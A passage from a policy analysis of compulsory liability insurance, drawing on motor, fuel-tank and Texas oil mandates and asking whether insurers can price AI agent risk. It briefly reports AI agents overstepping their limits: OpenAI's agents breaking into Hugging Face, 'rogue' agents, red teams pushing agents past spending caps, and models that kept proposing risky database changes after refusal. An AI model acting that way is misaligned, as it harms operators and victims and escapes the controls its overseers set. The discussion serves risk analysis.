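Motor insurance mandates may also create moral hazard among the drivers they push into buying cover. This is difficult to measure because dangerous roads may themselves lead more people to buy insurance. Cohen and Dehejia therefore looked only at changes in insurance that followed from a new mandate. They estimated that each one-percentage-point fall in the share of uninsured drivers raised road deaths by about 2%. They also found that "no-fault" laws, which limit victims' right to sue, raised deaths by about 6%. Both results suggest that drivers take less care when an accident would cost them less.

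If a mandate reduces the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points and each one-point reduction raises deaths by 2%, a typical mandate should raise deaths by about 5%. But when the study directly compared deaths with and without a mandate, it estimated a small fall overall and a small rise in the years closest to the new law, and neither was statistically significant.

Cohen and Dehejia suggest that people who stayed uninsured drove more carefully because they were now breaking the law, which offset some of the extra deaths. This is possible, but their method essentially divides the change in deaths that accompanies a mandate by the change in uninsured drivers, so if the change in deaths is uncertain, the 2% estimate is too. The estimate also lost statistical significance when they used only the years around each new law, although that left them with a third of the data.

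Fourteen states and Washington, DC, let unauthorized immigrants get driver's licenses. *Drivers Licenses for Unauthorized Immigrants and Auto Insurance* (2020) found that these policies raised insurance coverage by 1% and also increased claims, but found no link to deaths. This challenges the earlier evidence only indirectly, because the new policyholders gained licenses at the same time and may have started driving more.

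The motor insurance evidence therefore suggests, but does not prove, that a mandate can cause harm. It also does not settle whether the mandates were worthwhile. They led to more victims being compensated, but if the moral hazard estimate is right, they also increased the number of victims. Cohen and Dehejia could not tell which effect mattered more to the people at risk.

### Premiums that depended on the tank

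Michigan offers a better test of insurers' influence, because it changed who provided coverage without changing the requirement to have it. Under the state funds, a gas station typically paid about $100 a year per tank, however old or rusty the tank was. Fuel taxes paid for most of the cost. When the Michigan and Illinois funds ran out of money, Illinois raised its tax, but Michigan closed its fund to new claims. From July 1995, tank owners in Michigan had to buy private insurance.

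Private insurers based their prices on each tank's age, material, construction and leak history. These were one large insurer's basic yearly prices per tank in 2004.

| Age of tank | Single wall | Double wall |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 years | $284–339 | $185–221 |
| 16–20 years | $760–1,030 | $365–426 |
| More than 35 years | $1,850 | $620 |

At these prices, a new double-walled tank would save its owner more than $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, in present-day value, and it cost only $2,600 to $3,000 more than a single-walled one. Owners could also get a discount for better monitoring, and a past leak raised the premium by 10% to 20%.

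Leaks fell in all three states that Yin and colleagues studied, partly because federal rules were phasing out old equipment. They fell most in Michigan.

| State | Cover from mid-1995 | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1990–94 | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Private insurance | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | State fund | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | State fund | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

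Michigan reduced leaks by about 1.5 more per 100 sites each year than Illinois did. Over eight years, that came to more than 3,000 fewer leaks and about $400 million less in cleanup costs.

Station closures do not explain the difference, because the share of sites still in use fell from about 90% in 1990 to about a third in 2003 in both Michigan and Illinois. Yin and colleagues consider it unlikely that private insurance led Michigan's owners to hide more leaks to keep their premiums down, though they had no hard data on unreported leaks. Hiding a leak would have been risky, since failing to report a suspected leak could bring a fine of $11,000 a day and buyers normally test the soil before they purchase a site.

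Another weakness of the comparison is that only one state switched. Michigan also started with the highest leak rate, so it had the most room to improve. But its rate fell by a larger proportion as well as a larger amount, and in most years after the switch it was lower than Illinois's.

The results suggest that a mandate prevents more harm when careless operators pay higher premiums. They don't show whether compulsory insurance is better than none, because every station in the study had to be insured.

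### The producers that left Texas

A 2001 Texas law required oil and gas producers to obtain private cover for environmental damage. It applied to each producer at its next annual license renewal, between March 2002 and February 2003. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that the premium depended on a producer's ability to pay for damage and on its safety record. Boomhower (2019) studied the law's effects in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*.

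Many small producers left the industry. The table shows the share of established producers that left each year, with years running from March to February.

| Producers, by size | Year before the rule | Year it took effect | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
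| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

The smallest fifth of producers had revenue of less than about $26,600 a year, while the largest fifth had more than $1 million. Fewer producers left in the year after the rule than in the year before it, so some of those that left may have been about to quit anyway.

Environmental outcomes improved after the requirement. Departing firms abandoned about three wells a month without sealing them, down from about 16. Violations of water protection rules fell by about a quarter. Blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes from a well uncontrolled, fell by 69%, or by 51% when Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison. The blowout figure is the least reliable guide to what small firms did, because the records did not reliably show which company was responsible. Violations are better evidence, and small producers' violations dropped noticeably after the law passed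 while large producers' barely changed.

Some small producers became more careful, and those with the worst environmental records tended to leave. Other companies took over many of their better sites. In the year the rule took effect, 12.8% of the high-quality sites belonging to the smallest three-fifths of producers changed hands, compared with 3.9% in neighboring years. Most of the production that small firms gave up went to larger firms with better records, and the rest was expensive and may have done more harm than good.

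However, *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, finds that US wells that earn little money are especially likely to pass to companies with lower revenue, and that owners are less likely to seal a well after it changes hands. A business could similarly transfer its riskiest AI agents to a separate company with no assets. To prevent this, an insurance requirement would have to apply to whoever runs the agent, with a coverage limit based on the damage the agent could do rather than the company's size.

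### Why the results differ

Workers' compensation, which pays employees for injuries at work regardless of fault, is another case where insurance pricing seems to have reduced harm. In *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation*, Moore and Viscusi (1989) combined a 1982 household survey with federal data on deaths at work. They estimated that fatality rates would be more than 20% higher without the system, because higher premiums gave employers a reason to make work safer, and this outweighed any moral hazard. They inferred this from how deaths varied with benefit levels, not from a place that had abolished the system. Workers' compensation changes both who is liable and who has insurance, so the estimate reflects the combined effect.

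What insurers could observe differed a great deal between these industries.

| Mandate | What insurers could observe | Did price follow risk? | Effect on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor insurance | The driver's age, car and record, but not speed or attention on a given trip | Partly | Possibly more deaths |
| Fuel tanks in Michigan | The tank's age, material and past leaks | Closely | Fewer leaks than under a state fund |
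| Oil production in Texas | The firm's finances and safety record | Yes | Fewer abandoned wells and violations |
| Workers' compensation | The type of work and past injuries | Yes, mainly for large employers | An estimated reduction in deaths |

Shavell expected insurers to be better at checking equipment than behavior. This fits the fact that a steel tank stays the same after the inspector leaves, while a motorist can drive well for years and then look at a phone at the wheel. Insurers can also judge large employers more easily than small ones, because an employer with 10,000 workers has enough injuries each year to indicate how safe it is, while one with five workers may go a decade without a serious injury whether it is careful or not.

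Surety bonds also help explain the Texas result. Many oil producers meet such requirements with a bond instead of insurance. If the producer fails to clean up, the surety company pays the state and then tries to recover the money from the producer. AssuredPartners' *What New Mexicos Plugging and Abandonment Bonding Proposal Could Mean for Operators* reports that most sureties ask for collateral worth 50% to 100% of the bond. AssuredPartners is a broker for these bonds and was describing New Mexico, but the principle is general. A producer that has pledged its own money still loses it after an accident, so a bond creates little moral hazard. The Texas evidence therefore supports requiring operators to put up security more strongly than it supports requiring them to buy ordinary liability insurance.

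### Can insurers act as regulators?

Legal scholars disagree about how far insurers can take over regulators' work. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that insurers regulate conduct well. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue that insurers often lack the information or the incentive to do so.

Fuel tanks are a good example for those who think compulsory insurance works. In *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) argue that insurance can work on small firms when fines and safety rules do not. Small firms often ignore the rules and can escape fines by going bankrupt, but they must pay insurance premiums before any accident, while they still have money.

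The skeptics are right that insurers do not always gain from prevention. Suppose an insurer spends £3,000 examining a client's agent and getting its faults fixed, which cuts expected claims by £2,000 a year. Policies usually last one year, so the insurer loses money unless the client renews. A rival that paid nothing for the examination can offer the now safer client a lower price. Insurers as a group need premiums to exceed claims, but they have little reason to want an industry with no accidents, since nobody would then buy insurance.

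The history of tank insurance also suggests that insurers rely on regulators more than the optimists suggest. In the 1980s, gas stations complained that private cover was expensive and hard to find. The federal government then set technical standards for tanks and gave owners of old tanks until 1998 to make them resistant to corrosion. Insurers often refused to cover tanks that did not meet the government's standards, even years before the deadline, but they did not have to write those standards themselves. Insurers of agents would likewise find it easier to demand good controls, such as restricted keys, spending limits and separate backups, if an authority first published a list of them.

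### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance, which covers businesses against hacking and lost data, is the closest digital comparison. Insurers commonly ask applicants whether employees need a second proof of identity to log in, and whether the business keeps backups away from its main network. Some also scan an applicant's systems over the internet for known weaknesses. Insurers could ask similar questions about an agent, including an almost identical one about backups.

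It is harder to tell whether these requirements prevent losses. Most businesses buy cyber insurance by choice, so those with good security and few claims may have been careful before they bought it. Simply comparing insured and uninsured businesses could therefore overstate the insurer's effect, just as early studies overstated the effect of driving courses that attracted careful teenagers. Tank owners in Michigan, by contrast, had to switch to private insurance.

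A fall in claims after insurers tighten their requirements is also ambiguous. Security may have improved, but criminals may also have attacked less often that year, or insurers may have dropped their riskiest customers. Unlike rust, attackers also look for another way in when a defense improves. Cyber insurance therefore shows that insurers are willing to ask about digital controls, but it provides much weaker evidence that asking reduces harm than the Michigan study does.

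An agent's risks fall somewhere between those of a tank and those of a computer network. The refund agent's daily limit is like the wall of a tank, because an insurer can check it and it works whether or not anyone is paying attention. The employee who reviews refunds is more like a driver, because the review depends on the employee's attention. If outsiders try to trick the agent into paying them, the insurer also has to deal with opponents who adapt, as it does when it insures a computer network.

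### What an agent mandate would need

Insurers would first need to check the controls that do most to limit damage, and keep checking them. Operators can change an agent's permissions quickly, so an automatic report of each change from the payment company or cloud provider would work better than a yearly questionnaire.

The discount for good controls would also have to exceed their cost, as it did for double-walled tanks. Suppose a restricted key, a separate backup and regular restore tests cost a one-person business £600 a year in lost working time. If annual insurance costs £2,400 without these controls and £1,500 with them, adopting them saves the owner £300 a year overall. If insurance costs only £400 without them, no discount could cover the cost of the controls.

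A low premium is not a problem if the operator's agent is unlikely to hurt anyone. But if the premium is low only because the law requires little coverage, a legislature could not rely on it to make the operator careful and would have to require the most important controls directly.

Operators also need to keep some of their own money at risk. One way is to let the insurer refuse to pay if the operator removed a spending limit it had promised to keep. That would punish the operator but could leave the victim with nothing. A law could instead make the insurer pay the victim, as motor insurers must, and let the insurer recover the money from the operator, as a surety does. An operator with few assets would have little to lose unless it had put up collateral, which small operators find hard to provide.

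A mandate that met none of these conditions could still be worth having for the sake of victims. Its supporters should then defend it as a way to pay for accidents and expect some moral hazard, particularly among operators with enough assets at stake to be careful without insurance.

### Small operators after a mandate

The departure of small producers from Texas was a drawback of the rule, but it was also one of the ways the rule reduced harm, because the worst producers left and better ones took over much of their work. Similarly, a contractor that could not afford insurance for an agent with access to client databases might lose the work to a larger firm with better controls, and the clients would probably be safer.

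But Texas insurers could look at a producer's safety record. A new one-person business has no record and little money. If insurers turned away everyone in that position, a mandate would remove careful newcomers along with careless ones.

Small oil producers already have this difficulty. Nathan McLeland, the head of M&K Oil, said his company had tried several times to buy a $25,000 bond but found nobody willing to provide one, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Wyoming 'Future-Proofs' Oil And Gas Industry With Nation's First Bonding Pool* (2026). The company had to put up the whole amount in cash. Wyoming has since set up a pool to help producers meet bond requirements.

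Compulsory insurance need not drive out as many businesses as it did in Texas. Michigan's switch to private insurance added roughly $1,000 to $3,000 a year to a station's costs, which Yin and colleagues think was too little to close a site that had cost $100,000 or more to buy and develop. An agent operator usually has no such investment to protect. If a business saves £4,000 a year by using an agent, a £3,000 premium would take most of that saving, and the owner could stop using the agent immediately.

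Michigan and Illinois tried to keep small gas stations in business by creating public funds with a low, flat fee. Both funds ran out of money and gave owners almost no reason to replace a leaking tank. A legislature that wants to keep small AI operators in business would do better to subsidize inspections of their agents, which cost about the same however safe the agent is, and leave the operators to pay premiums that depend on what the inspector finds.

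## Whether insurers can price agent risk

Michigan's insurers could price coverage for a fuel tank based on its age, walls and past leaks. Insurers of AI agents have few past claims to use, and agents change so quickly that last year's claims may be a poor guide to this year's. If insurers can't tell which agents are riskier, requiring insurance will do little to make operators careful.

### How insurers build a premium

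To price a policy, an insurer estimates the claims it will pay by multiplying frequency (how often losses happen) by severity (how much each one costs). It then adds its expenses and a charge for capital, the money it must hold to pay claims in an unusually bad year. The charge covers the return expected by the investors who supply that money.

Suppose an operator has a 1% chance each year of causing a $2 million loss. The expected claim is $20,000 a year. If selling the policy, inspecting the agent and handling claims cost another $5,000, the insurer must charge $25,000 plus a return for its investors.

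Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, propose a similar formula for agents. It multiplies severity, the chance of failure and the amount of use, then adjusts the result for the agent's design, the industry and the chance that many customers will claim at once. Cristian Trout, the lead author, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for AI agents and will sell more if businesses trust this kind of pricing.

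Frequency is hard to estimate partly because use of agents keeps growing. AIUC compared an index of public incidents involving advanced AI with an index of its use. Between 2023 and 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year while use grew by about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80%, but the number of incidents roughly quadrupled. If claims followed the same pattern, an insurer that charged by number of employees would have collected the same premiums for about four times as many claims. Trout and colleagues consider the data too noisy for firm conclusions, but they want insurers to charge by use, for example by how often an operator's agent calls the model.

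The size of a loss depends heavily on what the operator lets the agent access. The same model could wrongly refund £40 at one business and delete records worth £200,000 at another.

Insurers' expenses are high because they have to retest an agent whenever it changes. A $3,000 test repeated every quarter would add $12,000 a year to the premium. That might be worthwhile for an operator with $20,000 of expected claims, but not for someone running an agent at home.

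### Berliner's nine tests

In 1982, Baruch Berliner, an actuary at Swiss Re, published nine tests of whether private insurers can cover a risk. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), written for the insurance industry's think tank, the Geneva Association, applies them to generative AI.

| Test | What it asks | Main difficulty with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Do losses happen by chance, at a rate insurers can estimate? | Without systematic checks, insurers cannot tell whether failures are random |
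| Maximum loss | Could an insurer survive the worst case? | Fails: one fault could disrupt many businesses |
| Average loss | Is the typical loss moderate? | Fails: fines and large-scale misinformation can be very expensive |
| Frequency | Are there enough losses to learn from? | Too few so far, but probably enough in the medium term |
| Information | Does the insurer know almost as much as the customer? | Fails: insurers struggle to check how customers manage their systems |
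| Premiums | Can a price cover the losses and still be affordable? | Uncertainty raises prices, which hurts small businesses most |
| Limits | Will insurers sell as much cover as customers need? | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | Is the cover socially acceptable? | Some uses produce harmful or biased content |
| Legality | Is the law clear enough to write a policy? | Law on liability, copyright and AI is still changing |

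The Geneva Association calls these ratings subjective. Of the six tests that generative AI does not fail outright, five present some difficulty and one presents little, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. (One list in that paper names frequency as a failure instead of average loss, but the Association's own summary names average loss.)

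CSIS illustrates the problem with average losses by comparing four cases. Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline 812 Canadian dollars, a fraudster using a faked video of executives took $25 million from the engineering firm Arup, a company is claiming $110 million from Google for defamation, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion over copyright. These are four different kinds of loss, so an insurer wouldn't average them, just as it wouldn't average warehouse fires and car accidents. The comparison is a good reason not to sell one policy for "AI", but insurers may still be able to price a narrower risk, such as wrong refunds.

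The ratings also cover generative AI in general, and agents might score differently. An agent that can move money or delete files could cause larger losses than a chatbot. But an operator can limit the worst loss from an agent's payments by capping them, which isn't possible for the damage a false statement causes. Agents also log their actions, which could help insurers with the information test if customers share the logs.

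Insurers seem to know little about their customers' agents. In one survey of the Lloyd's insurance market in London, nearly half of underwriters (the people who judge and price risks) thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a survey of businesses, only one in five said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. Trout and colleagues concede that good underwriters may have picked customers who manage AI risk better than most, but doubt that this explains the whole gap between the surveys.

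### Exclusions and specialist cover in late 2026

Many businesses with insurance for their agents have it by accident. Older policies do not mention AI, so they may cover an agent's mistakes even though the insurer never charged for that risk. Insurers call this silent cover. According to Trout and colleagues, over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was in such policies as of March 2026.

A customer often cannot be sure what such a policy covers until a court decides. In February 2026, a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims over social media addiction.

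Insurers are now removing AI from their ordinary policies. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, created optional clauses, available from January 2026, that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. More than 60 insurance groups have applied to use AI exclusions, and CSIS reports that state regulators had approved over 80% of insurers' requests by April. Insurers with approval don't have to use the exclusions. AIG, for example, obtained the option to exclude AI but says it has no current plans to do so.

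The standard wording defines generative AI as a system trained on data that can create content, including text and code. That would include most agents. The insurer W. R. Berkley proposed a broader clause excluding claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a retailer could lose its cover if a customer's lawyer blamed an agent for an employee's mistake. Verisk, which owns the Insurance Services Office, confirmed in July that it was working on exclusions specifically for agents.

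Cyber insurance policies may also have gaps. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a review with input from about 700 corporate security chiefs advised firms to check how their policies define "user". If the word means only employees and contractors, the policy may not cover what a rogue agent does.

Many customers do not expect such gaps. The Geneva Association surveyed 600 people who help buy insurance for businesses in six countries. Over 60% of those at medium-sized and large firms thought their existing policies covered generative AI.

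A few insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Armilla offers limits of up to $25 million and AIUC up to $50 million. Munich Re pays out if an AI system's measured performance falls below an agreed level. In June 2026, CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its products. OpenAI has reportedly bought up to $300 million of cover, which is small compared with the claims against it.

A limit of $25 million is far more than most small operators would need, so their larger obstacles are eligibility and price. One early product, from AXA XL, covers companies that develop or run their own generative models but not companies that use a service such as ChatGPT. Most small operators rent their models, so they would not qualify. They may also be reluctant to pay. In the Geneva Association's survey, over 70% of medium-sized and large firms would pay at least 10% more for AI cover, but fewer than 40%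 of the smallest firms would.

CSIS fears that exclusions will slow the use of AI, because many businesses avoid activities they can't insure. The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think such fears are exaggerated. They argue that existing policies already pay some AI claims and that a specialist market will develop, as it did for cyber risks. Such a market may well develop, but the cyber market took roughly 20 years to mature. If a legislature wanted compulsory insurance sooner, insurers would need another way to set prices.

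### Test results instead of past claims

An insurer that has no record of an agent's failures can estimate losses by testing the agent. Suppose it gives a refund agent 10,000 simulated complaints, and the agent makes 20 wrong payments that average £60. The expected loss is 12p per complaint. A retailer that handles 20,000 complaints a year would expect to lose £2,400 a year, if real customers behave like the simulated ones.

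Insurers can also estimate how large losses could be by hiring red teams, testers who try to make the agent misbehave. If a red team with plenty of time cannot get the agent to pay more than its daily limit, the insurer has some evidence that the limit works. Trout and colleagues prefer such tests to past claims in one respect, because the tests measure the agent as it is now.

An insurer can learn little about rare disasters from either a clean record or clean tests. If the same 10,000 tests produce no deletion of the customer database, the insurer can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about three in 10,000. For this retailer, that could still mean up to six deletions a year. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 clean tests, and the insurer would have to start again when the developer released a new model. Checking that the agent's key cannot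 delete the database would be cheaper.

Trout and colleagues point out that nuclear insurers priced accident risk accurately by the 1970s with very little data, and they credit this partly to on-site inspections and specialist engineers. This is encouraging, but agents change far faster than reactors, so an inspection of an agent would go out of date sooner.

### AIUC-1 and ElevenLabs

An insurer can reduce the cost of testing by relying on a shared standard, such as AIUC-1, which AIUC publishes and revises every quarter. To earn and keep a certificate, a company must have outside testers evaluate its agent every quarter, and the agent must reach set scores. The standard also requires particular safeguards. Those against false statements include citations that users can see and filters that check an agent's answers against source material.

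Other standards require much less. The international standard ISO 42001 requires organizations to define and document how they check their AI systems, but it does not mention false statements by models or set a minimum score. An ISO 42001 certificate could show an insurer that a company has a checking process, but not how often its agent fails.

AIUC makes certification a condition of its insurance. In February 2026, ElevenLabs, a developer of voice agents, became one of its named policyholders. So at least one insurer will accept test results in place of a claims record. Insurers will need years of claims to establish whether certified agents cause fewer losses. ElevenLabs' certificate also could not measure the risks a retailer would create by connecting one of the company's voice agents to a payments account.

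AIUC has a financial interest in both the standard and the insurance. Weil would see that as a strength, but the company that sets the price does not always pay the claims. Armilla, for instance, is an agency that sells policies backed by other insurers' capital. How careful such an agency is depends partly on how much it loses when it misjudges a customer.

### Prices from activity logs

A test can measure how an agent behaves, but the cost of a mistake depends on whose systems the agent is using. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes pricing each task based on the customer, the kind of work and the log of what the agent did.

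The software sorts each logged action into a type, such as reading, writing, paying or deleting. It then scores the action on how hard it would be to undo, how much it could affect, how uncertain the outcome is, how late in the task it comes and how clearly the insurer could trace a loss to it. An action with no lasting effect scores zero overall, regardless of the other factors. The software combines the scores with the customer's assets and the policy's terms to estimate the expected claim.

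Suppose an insurer estimates from the log that a contractor's agent has a 1% chance of destroying records worth £200,000. If the cause of the loss might be hard to prove, the method reduces the expected claim slightly, say by multiplying it by 0.9. With a £5,000 deductible and a £250,000 limit, the insurer would pay £195,000 for the loss, so the expected claim is 1% × 0.9 × £195,000, or £1,755. With a £100,000 limit, the expected claim would be £900.

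Xu and colleagues tested the method on 25,000 simulated tasks for four types of customer. Charging everyone the same price produced an average error of $17,700 per task, compared with $569 for prices based on the logs. Under the flat price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while some financial firms underpaid by up to $55,000. When simulated customers could leave, the low-risk ones did, and the flat price rose.

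These results show that a flat price would be a mistake if agents' risks differ as much as the simulation assumed. Xu and colleagues could not test whether the log-based prices are right, because they had no real claims for comparison and calculated the "true" losses with their own rules. Reviewers accepted 295 of 300 resulting labels, which suggests the rules are reasonable but does not confirm the dollar amounts.

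The evidence from real logs is more modest. On 5,000 coding tasks, the method identified the riskier of two tasks about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A more complex model reached 68% but was harder to explain to customers. On 1,000 real coding tasks with estimated losses, using the scores to choose which tasks a person should review cut the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72%. People reviewed 18.8% of the tasks, while a panel of AI reviewers had to check 51.3% to achieve the same reduction.

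In a simulation, accurate prices alone did not keep the insurer solvent. Adding a large charge for the worst losses raised the share of cases in which premiums covered costs from 4.5% to 79.8%, but fewer customers then bought insurance.

The method also works only when an agent has a defined job and fixed permissions, so that its logs can be compared with those of similar agents. It doesn't work for someone who asks OpenClaw to sort email one day and trade shares the next.

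### A charge for each action

Chen (2026) suggests in *Insuring Every Action* setting a price before each risky action instead of once a year. The operator starts with a reserve budget. When the agent proposes an action, the system calculates how much riskier that action is than a safe alternative and charges the difference to the budget. If too little remains, the system carries out the safe alternative.

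Chen sorts actions into seven classes: reading, adding data, changing data, destroying data, small payments, large payments and commitments to outsiders. Suppose a retailer sets a budget of £1,000. Reading orders and making £40 refunds use none of it, because the contract approves them in advance. A £400 refund uses £60. The agent then proposes deleting 5,000 customer records, which would use £950. Only £940 remains, so the system logs the proposal and deletes nothing.

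Chen tried this in four settings: database changes, refunds, and published records of agents doing retail and airline work. The reserve needed to let through half of the agents' authority ranged from 289 to 6,457 units, a 22-fold difference, which is more evidence against a single price for all agents. In a live test, three models proposed changes to a real database. With a low budget, the system prevented losses from all three, unsurprisingly, since a low budget blocks most dangerous actions. Some models continued to propose risky actions after a refusal more often than others did, so an insurer might reasonably charge more for those models.

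The system is better at limiting losses than at helping an insurer set an annual premium. Small payments don't count against the budget, so a misunderstanding could lead to a thousand wrong £40 refunds without using any of it. A retailer would still need a daily limit on the total.

### A thousand operators and one model

All these methods estimate the risk of one agent at a time. Insurers also have to consider how many agents could fail together.

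Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 operators, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $2 million loss. It expects ten losses a year, or $20 million. If the losses are unrelated, the total will usually be close to that, and will reach $40 million in only about one year in 300.

Now suppose half of each operator's risk comes from a possible fault in a model they all use. The insurer still pays $20 million a year on average. Half of that covers unrelated losses, and half covers a one-in-200 chance each year that the model fails and every operator loses $2 million. But if the model does fail, the insurer owes $2 billion at once, a danger insurers call accumulation risk.

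The insurer probably would not see the problem in its own records. In most years it would pay about $10 million in claims, and it would have a 95% chance of going ten years without the shared fault. It might conclude that it was charging twice as much as it needed to. A rival that halved its prices would look efficient until the model failed.

The table shows how the shared fault affects the premium if investors want an 8% annual return on their capital and the insurer holds enough to pay claims in the worst year in 200.

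| | Unrelated losses | Half the risk from a shared fault | Shared fault excluded from the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital the insurer needs | $18 million | $1.98 billion | $14 million |
| Expected claims per operator | $20,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Expenses per operator | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Charge for capital per operator | $1,440 | $158,400 | $1,120 |
| Premium | $26,440 | $183,400 | $16,120 |

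Expected claims are the same in the first two columns, but the premium is about seven times higher when half the risk comes from a shared fault. A large reinsurer, which insures other insurers, could charge less because it also covers unrelated disasters, such as hurricanes, that are unlikely to happen in the same year. The shared fault would still be expensive to cover.

Insurers cannot eliminate the risk of a shared fault by signing up more operators. When losses are unrelated, the average claim per operator typically varies by about $6,300 from year to year with 1,000 operators, and by only $630 with 100,000. Xu and colleagues show that with a shared fault, the variance of the average claim never falls below q(1 − q)(S − I)², where q is the chance of the fault, S is each operator's loss when it happens, and I is each operator's expected loss when it does not. With these figures, the average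 claim varies by at least $140,000, however many operators join.

Insurers' current practice is close to the last column of the table. Trout and colleagues report that insurers control accumulation risk by excluding failures of widely used models and keeping coverage limits low. This makes policies affordable, but it leaves victims unpaid in the year when the most people need compensation. The exclusion is also hard to apply because, without good logs, an insurer often cannot tell whether a model's fault or an operator's settings caused the loss.

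A single fault would cause smaller losses if operators used different models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI supply over 80% of the models that businesses rent. If the 1,000 operators split evenly among three models with unrelated faults, a single fault would cost about $667 million instead of $2 billion, though one of the three models would fail about once every 67 years. Many companies that build agents already keep a second provider's model as a backup, which helps if the first model stops working but not if it has already deleted the records.

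Operators can share other weaknesses if they rely on the same cloud company or agent software. Researchers found a flaw that could have exposed customer data through every agent built with Salesforce's Agentforce product. A court ruling that made operators liable for a new kind of harm would also affect all of them at once.

Private insurers can cover a $2 billion loss. Trout and colleagues expect them to cope with disasters costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars. The harder problem is that nobody knows how likely a shared fault is. If the annual chance were one in 20 instead of one in 200, the expected cost would be $100 million a year instead of $10 million, yet ten years without a shared fault would not be unusual in either case.

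### Data, verifiers, pools and backstops

CSIS recommends four measures, starting with a national database of AI incidents. Companies could report ordinary incidents voluntarily, with their names removed and some legal protection, as pilots have done in the United States since 1976. The law would require reports of severe incidents in health care and critical infrastructure.

Shared data would help insurers estimate ordinary losses. An insurer with 1,000 customers that saw ten losses in a year could estimate only that the yearly risk was probably between 0.4% and 1.6%. Ten insurers that pooled their records and saw 100 losses among 10,000 customers could narrow that range to between 0.8% and 1.2%. One insurer would need ten years to collect as much data, and the agents would change during that time.

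Incident data can also prevent losses. Since the 1980s, American anesthesiologists have studied malpractice insurers' old claims to find out what went wrong. Trout and colleagues credit this work with much of the fall in patient deaths, from about one in 10,000 in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. Insurers cut premiums by 15% to 25% for doctors who adopted the resulting practices. A database would do less to prevent the shared fault, which may never have happened before, although reports of near misses might give some warning.

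CSIS also proposes that state regulators set a deadline for insurers to declare whether each type of policy covers AI. Lloyd's did this for cyber risks from 2019. Some insurers would respond by adding exclusions, but operators would at least know they needed other cover.

CSIS also wants more governments to license private verifiers of AI systems, as Connecticut's pilot allows. CSIS's research received funding from Fathom, the nonprofit that developed this idea, so CSIS is not a neutral judge of it. Verifiers could tell an insurer which tools and safeguards a customer actually uses, which would address the information test that generative AI fails. A bill in Ohio would bar verifiers' staff from owning shares in the companies they check. That would remove one conflict of interest, but Weil's objection about repeat business would still apply if companies choose and pay their verifiers. Checking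 1,000 operators individually also would not address a fault in the model they share, unless the verifier checks the model too.

Operators could form a mutual pool, as shipowners do. This works well when only a few members have accidents each year. But if 1,000 operators relied on the same model and its failure cost each of them $2 million, each member's equal share of the total would also be $2 million, so the pool would not reduce anyone's loss. A useful pool would need members who rely on different models, or contributions from the developers.

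For the largest losses, CSIS recommends preparing a backstop modeled on the Price-Anderson Act, a 1957 law on nuclear accidents. Under that law, each plant's own insurance pays first. If it runs out, all plant operators pay into a second layer after the accident, and the federal government backs both layers. Trout and colleagues suggest an AI version with about $500 million of private insurance, followed by an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars.

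In the example, private insurance would pay the first $500 million of the $2 billion, and the industry would have to pay the other $1.5 billion. If the operators paid, each would owe $1.5 million just after its own agent had caused a $2 million loss, and many would go bankrupt. If three developers paid equally, each would owe $500 million, which the largest could probably afford. A Price-Anderson law for agents would therefore have to make developers pay most of the second layer, even if operators bought the insurance for the first.

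The nuclear comparison has limits. The United States has about a hundred commercial reactors, all at known sites, and an accident at one does not usually damage the others. A faulty model could cause small losses in thousands of businesses, and someone would have to decide whether those losses counted as one event. Disputes over coverage can be slow and expensive. Merck and its insurers argued over whether a war exclusion applied to about $1.4 billion of losses from a 2017 cyberattack, and settled only in 2024.

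A government promise to cover losses has value even if it is never used, so CSIS underestimates the cost of a backstop when it says an unused one would cost nothing. If the government covered the $1.5 billion layer for free, it would take on an expected loss of $7.5 million a year, a subsidy of $7,500 per operator. Operators and developers would also have less reason to avoid depending on a single model. CSIS acknowledges similar criticism of the American backstop for terrorism insurance and prefers Price-Anderson because it uses industry money before public money.

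### What insurers could price now

The most promising risks involve agents with narrow jobs, fixed permissions and losses that an insurer can cap.

| Risk | Can insurers price it now? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds by an agent with a daily limit | Yes | Tests can estimate how often it errs, and the limit caps the loss |
| A contractor's agent destroying a client's records | Probably, if the insurer can check the agent's permissions and backups | Such losses are rare, but the cost of rebuilding records is fairly predictable |
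| An agent defaming a stranger | Roughly | Human cases indicate what a claim costs, but not how often agents will cause one |
| A home agent whose tasks and permissions keep changing | Only with a low limit | Its past behavior reveals little about its next task |
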